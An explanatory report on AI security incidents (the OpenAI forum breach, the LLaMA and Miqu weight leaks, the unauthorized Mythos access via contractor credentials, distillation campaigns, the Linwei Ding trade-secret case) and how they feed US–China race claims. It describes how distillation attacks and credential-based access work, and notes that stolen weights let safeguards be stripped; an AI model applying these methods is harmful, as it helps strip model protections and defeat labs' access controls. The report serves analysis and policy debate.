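# AI trade-secret theft, breaches and distillation claims, and their effect on US–China race rhetoric

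## What an AI company can lose, and what the US–China race claim says

A few American companies make the most capable AI models in the world. Since 2023, US officials, the companies and many commentators have said that China is taking the technology behind those models. They point to a small number of incidents: a breach of an internal forum at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; the prosecution of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied confidential files from Google; and accusations that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies trained their models on answers from American models. These incidents have become evidence for a larger argument that the United States is in a race with China over AI and so has to guard its labs.

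Breaches, trade-secret theft and distillation are different kinds of incident. A breach is unauthorized entry, and the intruder may take nothing of value. Trade-secret theft means taking information that has value because its owner keeps it secret. US law treats this theft as economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body that government controls. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require a break-in.

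### What a frontier lab holds

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their most obvious asset is their models' weights, the numbers the models learned in training. RAND (2024), a US research organization, put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and, by RAND's account, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. The computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words at the time. The thief might be able to infer the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, from the stolen file itself.

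A company whose weights are copied also loses control over how people use them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of an AI system's safeguards are in the weights, so whoever holds the file could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that weights reveal little about how a model was made beyond its architecture, unless the lab trained it on internal documents, in which case a thief could recover some of their contents by asking the model. A stolen model also loses value as the owner releases better ones.

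An AI company can also lose algorithmic secrets, its unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), these include methods for the main training run, for improving the model afterward, and for running it cheaply. The study cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company two years behind in technique needs about eight times the computing power to match the leader.

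Some of these secrets are very small. Experts at a workshop for the study said that an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models use. A stolen training method can't be run like a stolen model, so it is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to use it, except to sell to someone who has them. For a rival that has all three, the method may be worth more than a stolen model, because it improves every later model the rival trains. How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon others find the same method, which can take weeks or years.

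Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls algorithmic secrets the "blueprints" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He predicted that the coming breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. This forecast was about methods that were not yet finished, and there is much less evidence for it than for the historical estimate of efficiency gains.

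Some companies also design their own chips and data centers. The Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives examples of such secrets: the architecture of Google's custom AI chips, the network card that carries data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A design document helps a rival less than a weight file does, because engineers have to understand and adapt the design, and someone has to pay for the building and the hardware.

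Anyone with an advanced chip design also needs a factory to make the chip. This is particularly hard for Chinese firms, because US rules apply to foreign factories that use American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that observers saw one set of rule changes in 2023 as an attempt to stop Chinese designers from sending advanced chip designs to factories in places such as Taiwan. The software may be easier for a rival to use than the chip designs, at least where the rival can adapt it to chips it already owns.

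A competitor can also buy a lab's model answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, which labs routinely apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to distillation done through false accounts or from countries where it does not sell, which accusers call illicit distillation. In either case, the competitor gets examples of good answers but not the model's weights, so it still needs a model of its own and the chips to train it.

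### Four ways of losing it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalog 44 techniques for obtaining algorithmic secrets, most of which they carried over from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Nearly all the AI cases involve one of four routes: an insider copies the material, an outsider breaks in, the company exposes it by accident, or a customer extracts it through ordinary queries.

Insiders already have the access that an intruder would need to gain. A foreign intelligence service or a competitor may bribe or blackmail them, or get its own candidate hired, and some insiders act on their own. The experts the RAND team consulted treated human sources as the highest-priority threat. Copying a frontier model's weights is easier to notice because they run to terabytes, whereas a design file fits on a laptop and a person can memorize a training trick. Insider theft is also hard to distinguish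 from ordinary job changes. As Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Most of them have nothing to do with a foreign state.

RAND's scale of outside attackers runs from one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000 to a state-backed operation with roughly a thousand specialists, years to work and up to $1 billion. The experts judged several methods, including using exposed passwords and tricking employees, feasible even for amateurs, so a successful break-in at a leading AI company is weak evidence that a government was involved.

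A company can expose its secrets by accident. An administrator might misconfigure a server, someone might leave a copy of a file in a less secure place, a researcher might say too much at a conference, or an internal coding assistant might show an employee material from a project they have no permission to see. The company may never learn whether an outsider took advantage. Leaks also make it harder to count stolen models. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. These statements are consistent if a leak does not automatically count as theft.

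When someone extracts a model's abilities through queries, each query looks like normal business. Anthropic describes the telltale pattern as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability. Companies guard against this with terms of service and checks on who is opening an account. Brundage doubts that a company can do much more without making its product less useful to honest customers.

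### Attribution and levels of certainty

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion or campaign, and on whose behalf. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who used it, and to the party ultimately responsible. In its invented example, a Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman and has been hijacked by a man in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen but belongs to a Russian crime group, and the head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence who complained about the San Francisco facility. An investigator who stopped after correctly identifying the hijacker as a Chinese citizen would probably blame the wrong country.

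Investigators try to identify an attacker from the techniques, malware and servers used, along with evidence about motive and intelligence from other sources. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) explains the three levels of confidence that US investigators state. High confidence means they see no reasonable doubt and no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

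The same document ranks public attributions of cyberattacks by the authority of whoever makes them. With some adjustment, the ranking also fits insider theft and distillation, and it gives five levels that recur in the AI cases: suspicion, a company's accusation, a government's accusation, a jury's verdict, and a finding that survives a judge's review.

Suspicion covers inferences from circumstances, such as a rival's unexpectedly fast progress, and press reports that rely on unnamed officials. Outsiders cannot examine the evidence, if there is any.

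An AI company's accusation is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service treats victims' claims as conjecture, its lowest category, because they rarely come with evidence, and it ranks cybersecurity firms' published research well above them. AI companies' claims fall somewhere between the two. When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026, it said it had identified them "with high confidence" and listed the kinds of evidence it had used, including IP addresses and request metadata. But Anthropic was also the alleged victim, a competitor of the accused and the holder of most of the records. A company that uses the phrase "high confidence" is also not bound by the investigators' definition.

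A government's accusation ordinarily carries more weight than a company's, because a government can draw on intercepted communications and other secrets that companies lack. But it may also keep its evidence secret, and it has policies to defend. An indictment carries more weight than an official's statement, because it commits prosecutors to specific allegations that they will have to prove. It is still an accusation, though, and the grand jury that approves it hears only the prosecution's case.

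A trial jury hears both sides and may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. The judge can still overrule a conviction. Under Rule 29 of the federal rules of criminal procedure, *Motion for a Judgment of Acquittal*, the judge must acquit on any charge for which the evidence is "insufficient to sustain a conviction", meaning that no reasonable jury could have convicted on that evidence. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge in Ding's trial threw out the guilty verdicts for economic espionage and upheld those for theft of trade secrets. Each charge must be proven separately, so one incident can include both a proven theft and an unproven link to a state.

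### The race claim

In its simplest form, the claim is that the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI, that the winner will gain an advantage the loser cannot undo, and that America must therefore do what it takes to win. This combines a description, a prediction and a prescription, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

The race claim describes the United States and China as competitors in AI. An FBI official used this language in the Justice Department's press release on Ding, referring to "today's high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence". There is good evidence that the two countries are competing. Leaders in both treat chips and AI as critical to economic and military strength, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in 2014 China set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030. But the word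 "race" also implies a finish line, and countries can compete for decades in steel or aircraft without reaching one.

The idea that the race has a finish line is a prediction that one side will gain a decisive advantage. For this to be true, a lead in AI models (the time by which one side's best models are ahead, usually given in months) would have to turn into lasting power before the other side caught up. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make race dynamics worse. If so, a lead lasts only as long as the security protecting it, which is a reason to protect the labs but also to doubt that being first brings a decisive advantage. A theft shows that somebody wanted to catch up, as companies do in most industries, but it does not by itself support the prediction.

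The prescription has two main versions, to move faster or to lock down the labs. People often call for both at once, but the two conflict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting algorithmic secrets from the most capable states would require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and communication. Brundage adds that dividing up information leaves fewer people looking at each research problem, which may slow progress. Someone who accepts both the description and the prediction still has to decide how much speed to give up for secrecy, or whether an agreement with China would work better than either.

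### Export controls

Washington has also tried to slow China down. Export controls require sellers to get a government license to send certain goods or technology abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers those on chips. Since 2018 it has restricted sales to listed Chinese companies, and since 2022 it has also restricted advanced AI chips, based on their technical performance, and the machines for making them. The stated aims include preserving the American lead and limiting China's military use of AI. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it. In January 2026 the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips on a case-by-case basis. In November the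 bureau tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from evading them by using chips in other countries' data centers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too.

Chip controls restrict hardware, but a Chinese company can obtain a training method or a million chatbot answers without importing any chips. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that distillation undermines them by giving Chinese labs another way to close the gap. It also argues that the controls remain worth having because large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

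## Breaches with no foreign state identified: OpenAI in 2023 and later cases

The earliest incident cited against China is a breach at OpenAI in early 2023, which nobody has publicly tied to China or any other government. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from a July 2024 New York Times report, which also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The report relied on two people familiar with the breach, who spoke anonymously because they were discussing sensitive company information. The Times acknowledged in the report that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

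### The breach and OpenAI's response

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, so the company lost algorithmic secrets, or at least conversations about them, but not model weights. No public account gives an example of what the hacker read, so it is hard to say how much the loss mattered. The hacker may have found a training method that could save a rival months of work, or only office conversations of no use to outsiders.

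OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

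The absence of customer data is good reason to think that customers were not harmed, but it doesn't show how much the stolen material was worth to a competitor. The belief that the hacker was a private individual is a fairly weak attribution, because it is OpenAI's own view of its own breach and reached the public through two anonymous people. The German technology site heise reported in *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI* that it was still unknown how the intruder got in, which systems were involved, how long the intruder could read the chats, and how OpenAI knew that the intruder was a private individual.

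The FBI might have been able to answer some of these questions, because it can compel internet companies to hand over records and can compare an intrusion with others it has tied to foreign governments. OpenAI did not involve the FBI, so the public has only the company's judgment to rely on. "No known ties" is also a weaker claim than "no ties", since a hacker can work for a government through intermediaries. Still, the Times reported no evidence that OpenAI was wrong, and many people break into companies out of curiosity or for money.

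### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Some OpenAI employees feared that if one hacker could read the forum, a foreign adversary such as China could steal the company's technology too. Leopold Aschenbrenner was then on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. After the breach, according to the Times, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

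Aschenbrenner gave his own account in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written the memo before the incident and shown it to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly called it helpful. It described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. A few weeks later there was "a major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy with him. The human resources department gave him a formal warning, and by his account someone there told him that it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

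A breach of a discussion forum would have worried Aschenbrenner more than it worried most people. He told Patel that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would hardly matter yet, and that people underrated the secrets of how to train the next models. A forum where researchers discuss their latest work is an obvious place to look for those secrets.

The incident he described may not have been the breach reported in the Times. The newspaper wrote that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast, but he did not name the incident in the interview. A footnote to the transcript withdraws an earlier link because it pointed to the wrong incident.

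The dates are also hard to reconcile with a link between the memo and this breach. Aschenbrenner said he left OpenAI right before his "cliff", the day a new employee first earns shares, usually a year after starting. Goldman (2025) reports in the Fortune profile *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that OpenAI fired him in April 2024. If his cliff was the usual one, he started around April 2023, the month in which executives told the staff about a breach that had already happened. That leaves almost no time for him to have written a memo weeks before the breach. His cliff may have come later than usual, or the Times may have confirmed the connection with its sources, but the link depends on the newspaper's account.

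The technology publication The Information first reported the dismissal. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo wrote that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what the two had leaked. They cited one person with knowledge of the situation.

Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it to three outside researchers for comments, and he said such sharing was normal at the company then. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because the company had already announced a four-year plan for its superalignment work. OpenAI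 also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation, because he had not at first remembered who received the document. He said the company told him that the earlier warning over the security memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him.

OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made. A month earlier, the company had not responded when the AI policy newsletter Transformer asked about his version for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Some retellings confused the details. Morris (2024) wrote in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, another Fortune article, that the alleged leak was to journalists, whereas Aschenbrenner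 described sharing a document with researchers.

Both sides agree that OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking, but they disagree about whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. His account is detailed, and parts of it don't flatter him, such as forgetting who had received the document. But he is the only public source for what the company told him in private. He also gave the interview on the day he published *Situational Awareness*, his essay series calling for much tighter security at the labs, and he was starting an investment firm built on the same ideas. OpenAI's denial is brief, and any company would want to deny punishing an employee for taking a security problem to the board. An outsider can't determine whether the memo contributed to the firing without seeing the memo, the written warning and the record of the firing.

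If OpenAI did fire Aschenbrenner for warning about Chinese espionage, that would reflect badly on how it treated an internal critic, but it would not make the hacker who broke into the forum more likely to have been Chinese.

### From one hacker to China

The Times reported OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual, but its headline said a hacker had stolen OpenAI's secrets, "raising fears that China could, too". The Star's version of the headline had "others" in place of "China". The article added that fears of a Chinese link to a hack of an American technology company were "not unreasonable". It cited testimony that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given to Congress the month before about Chinese hackers who used Microsoft's systems to attack federal government networks. The testimony was good evidence that Chinese hackers attack American technology companies, but it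 concerned a separate break-in at Microsoft.

Other outlets covered the breach differently. heise connected it to Aschenbrenner's warnings about Chinese espionage. Morris did not mention China and treated the breach mainly as a lapse by OpenAI, alongside the discovery that ChatGPT's Mac app had been storing users' conversations without encryption.

The reasoning behind the China version is that a state can do anything a private hacker can, so if a private hacker got in, a state could have too. This is sensible if the hacker used a weakness that any capable outsider could have found, such as a weak password or an employee who was easy to trick. It is less convincing if the hacker had a personal advantage, such as a friend at the company who had shared a login. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which it was. The argument also applies only to the forum. Access to employees' messages may not give access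 to the systems that hold the weights, and this hacker did not reach those systems.

An argument about what a state could do doesn't establish that a state carried out this intrusion. That would take evidence specific to the intrusion, such as the stolen material being found in Chinese possession, and the public has seen none.

OpenAI found out about this hacker, but an intelligence service, which takes more trouble to hide, might have used the same weakness without anyone noticing. This more modest worry is a good reason for a company to fix its security whoever the hacker was, and it doesn't require blaming China. The breach doesn't show how likely it is that a Chinese spy was also reading the forum.

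In October 2026, the press again linked a security weakness to China. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported on a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long sessions so that a model can continue them. Xint, a security company, said the flaw let its researchers move a model's reasoning traces, its written-out intermediate steps, from one model to another. This could make distillation cheaper. The headline was about what China might do with the traces, although it was security researchers testing OpenAI's system who had moved them.

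The Times report also said there was little evidence that the AI of 2024 posed a significant risk to national security. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else obtained her company's latest technology. This judgment was about 2024 models and soon became outdated. By April 2026, Anthropic was withholding a new model from the public because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks.

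### Later leaks and intrusions

In most of the later cases, an AI company lost control of something through a researcher, customer or supplier who had been given access or worked with its material. No foreign state has been publicly identified as being behind any of these cases either.

Two cases involved model weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. The leak most likely came from someone who had received the files legitimately or from someone they-shared them with, but Meta never publicly named a culprit. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recall those people had already downloaded.

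In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that it resembled models from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

These are presumably the irreversible leaks that RAND mentioned in 2024. They differ from a theft of weights kept on a company's own servers, because Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders. After the leaks, anyone, including Chinese developers, could download the files without espionage. The LLaMA leak soon mattered less to Chinese developers, because Meta released the next version openly in July 2023. Aschenbrenner told Patel a year later that China had some good language models because its developers were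 building on open ones such as Llama.

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a public release. The company blamed human error in packaging the software. According to CPO Magazine, a privacy and security publication, Anthropic said the leak exposed no credentials or sensitive information. The magazine also reported that developers were already building their own versions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and warned that competitors could now study the inner workings of Claude, Anthropic's model.

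That warning is overstated if it refers to the model itself. An agent's source code is the program around the model that determines what instructions and files the model receives, which tools it can use, and what happens to its answers. A competitor could learn a good deal from the code about building a coding product, but would not get the model's weights or Anthropic's method for training them.

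In spring 2026, Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, disclosed a breach. It said it was one of thousands of companies affected by tampering with LiteLLM, a free software tool that connects programs to AI models. A criminal extortion group claimed to have taken Mercor's data. A supplier like Mercor can hold information about its customers' projects that they want kept private, and the customers don't control how well it protects that information.

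Some of Mercor's data soon helped people gain unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. Anthropic had offered the preview to a group of companies that included Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to about 40 other organizations, so that they could test and secure their own systems. Members of a private online forum also got access on the day Anthropic announced the preview. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials and worked out where to find the model using details from the Mercor breach.

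Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity work. The source supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

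The forum members could send Mythos questions and read its answers, but nothing suggests that they had a copy of the model. Anthropic could shut them out by canceling the credentials, which would not have stopped someone who had the weights. Access alone can do harm, especially when a model finds weaknesses in software, and a rival with the same access could collect answers for distillation. Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach had required only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess on the first day.

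If this account is right, better security at Anthropic's own buildings and servers would not have kept the group out. The same is true of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. To prevent such losses, a lab has to give fewer outsiders access or monitor them more closely, and both make it harder to test a model with partners before releasing it widely.

### Whether a state has stolen a frontier model's weights

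As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, one whose weights the owner does not distribute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed weight theft of any kind by December 2025, and disclosures by companies and officials in 2026 support the same conclusion. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in February that Google had seen more attempts to copy its models' abilities through ordinary queries but had not observed direct attacks on frontier models.

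The US government's accusations have also been about distillation. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), the White House accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies by name. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) describes the accusation as one of distillation going back to late 2024. These officials were building a public case that Chinese companies were taking American AI, so they had strong reason to mention stolen weights if they could prove a theft and were free to talk about it.

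If the distillation accusations are true, the accused companies probably did not have the weights of the American models they were querying. A company with the weights could run the model on its own chips and generate as many answers as those chips allowed, so it would have little need to open false accounts and buy answers from the owner. This is a small piece of evidence, and it doesn't rule out a theft by an intelligence service that kept the weights to itself.

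How strongly the lack of a confirmed case counts against a theft depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Suppose someone puts the probability that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights at *p*, and the probability that such a theft would be public by now at *q*. Assuming no false reports, the lack of a confirmed case should change their estimate from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). With made-up numbers, someone who starts at 20% and thinks a theft had a 30% chance of becoming public should move to about 15%. If they put that chance at 90%, they should move to about 2%. The lack of a confirmed case can't raise the estimate, so it is a mistake to treat it as a sign of how well China has hidden a theft.

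A theft becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it, and a company may not always notice. The forum members who used Mythos reportedly avoided offensive tasks so as not to attract attention, and Anthropic's first public comment was that it was investigating "a report". This suggests, though it does not prove, that the company learned of the intrusion from journalists. A spy on the staff would be even harder to catch. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy in which the company promised protection against criminals, corporate spies and less targeted state hacking, but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". If a company doesn't claim it can stop such insiders, it can't offer much assurance that it would have detected them.

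A company that notices a breach may not disclose it. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for at least 15 months, and it became public only because two people talked to a reporter. American breach-reporting laws mostly protect personal data, so a company that loses only its own secrets may have no legal duty to announce the loss. An announcement could also upset customers and investors. A government that discovers a theft may also stay silent because an accusation can reveal to the thief how investigators found out.

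On the other hand, AI companies are bad at keeping embarrassing news secret. Employees and outsiders talk to reporters, which is how both the OpenAI breach and the Mythos intrusion became public. A stolen frontier model would be much bigger news, and more people in the company and in government would probably know about it. A long period without reports of such a theft is therefore some evidence that no company has detected one, but it isn't evidence against a theft that nobody has noticed.

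The publicly known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted the files for anyone to download, and someone gave Bloomberg a live demonstration of the access to Mythos. A state that stole weights would try to keep the theft secret. The public record would therefore consist mostly of accidents and cases involving amateurs or criminals, whether states were stealing from the labs regularly or had never succeeded.

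## Insider theft and espionage: the case of Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, unlike those breaches, led to a trial over China's role. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal files about the company's AI supercomputers, and he founded a startup in China while Google still employed him. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, but in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, leaving only those for theft.

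### The two offenses

Both offenses come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For either one, prosecutors have to prove that the information was a trade secret, which requires its owner to have taken reasonable steps to protect it. They also have to prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission. The offenses differ mainly in whom the defendant meant to benefit.

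| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The defendant intends an economic benefit for anyone other than the owner | The defendant intends or knows that the offense will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant intends or knows that the offense will injure the owner | No such requirement |
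| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such requirement |
| Maximum sentence for a person, per count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

The espionage law also covers theft for a company or institution that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A Chinese state-owned chipmaker would qualify, but a private company does not qualify just because it is in China.

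In 2025 Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the economic espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused. According to the legal news service Courthouse News, he wrote that the law contains no such requirement. Someone who steals a secret alone to help a foreign government can therefore be guilty even if that government knows nothing about it, so a conviction does not by itself show that a foreign government took part.

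### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers, and the job gave him authorized access to confidential designs. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023, he copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

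About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that was developing software to speed up AI on graphics chips. Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded and was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and he did not tell Google about either company.

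Zhisuan planned to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips. Ding had access to Google's version at work. The startup won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese incubator, and in November 2023 Ding agreed to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in return for investment. Four days later he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at MiraclePlus's Demo Day, which The Wire China (2026) called the most important presentation of his life. That week he also sent a Zhisuan chat group a company document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

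Google became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted all the non-public Google information he had. He did not mention the files from 2022 and 2023. He sent his resignation on December 26. The Justice Department said that he had downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, which means he did so after signing the statement.

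Google discovered the earlier uploads around December 29, about 19 months after they began, and only because it had learned of the Beijing pitch and searched Ding's network history. Security footage showed a coworker scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when Ding was in China. The coworker said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

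The jury could find Ding guilty of theft without accepting every detail in the indictment. But the false statement to Google, the badge scans and the late download are hard to explain if he thought he was allowed to keep the files.

### What the files contained

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three covered the internal workings of Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), the machines that house them, and the software that coordinates them. Two covered Google's machines and software for graphics chips (GPUs), which it buys from another company. The last two covered the chip design and software for a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

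None of the seven categories included model weights or methods for training a model, so Ding could not have used the files to run Gemini, Google's main AI model, or to learn how Google's researchers had made it so capable. The GPU material was probably more useful to a small startup than the TPU material, because a startup can buy GPUs but would have to get a chip like the TPU made.

Reuters noted that Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over its cloud computing rivals, Amazon and Microsoft, and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The files were commercially valuable whether or not a Chinese company could use them.

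Published accounts give very different figures for how much Ding took, because they count different things:

- The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and the second more than 1,000, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) recounts.
- The government's later total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. This appears to be everything he copied between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023.
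- The trade-secret charges concerned 105 of these documents, the number given in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.
- After the verdict, the Justice Department referred to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets.

The 2,000 pages are most likely the 105 documents, which would then average about 20 pages each, compared with about 11 for the whole collection. If so, about 8% of the documents and 14% of the pages were in dispute as trade secrets. Ding copied more than those 105 documents, but only some of the 14,000 pages he took were alleged to contain trade secrets.

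### The charges and the verdict

In March 2024 a grand jury charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and no espionage. The second indictment, in February 2025, charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each of seven categories of secrets.

The espionage counts required evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and the new indictment gave three main examples. In November 2023 he circulated a slide presentation, meant partly for investors, that cited Chinese government policies in favor of AI. Around December he prepared an application to a talent program in Shanghai, one of many that Chinese authorities use to attract people with skills and research from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from December 14 showed that the company intended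 to sell to government agencies and universities.

The investor presentation is weak evidence, because startups in any country mention government policies that might bring them customers. The talent application is somewhat stronger, because Ding said in it that his work would help China, although applicants for public money usually claim that their work will serve the public. The memo is the strongest of the three, because it named government bodies as customers, and a customer normally benefits from what it buys.

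All three examples came from the last weeks of 2023, but the indictment placed the alleged espionage between June 1, 2022, and April 17, 2023. Prosecutors needed the jury to use what Ding wrote at least seven months after that period ended to infer his intent when he copied the files.

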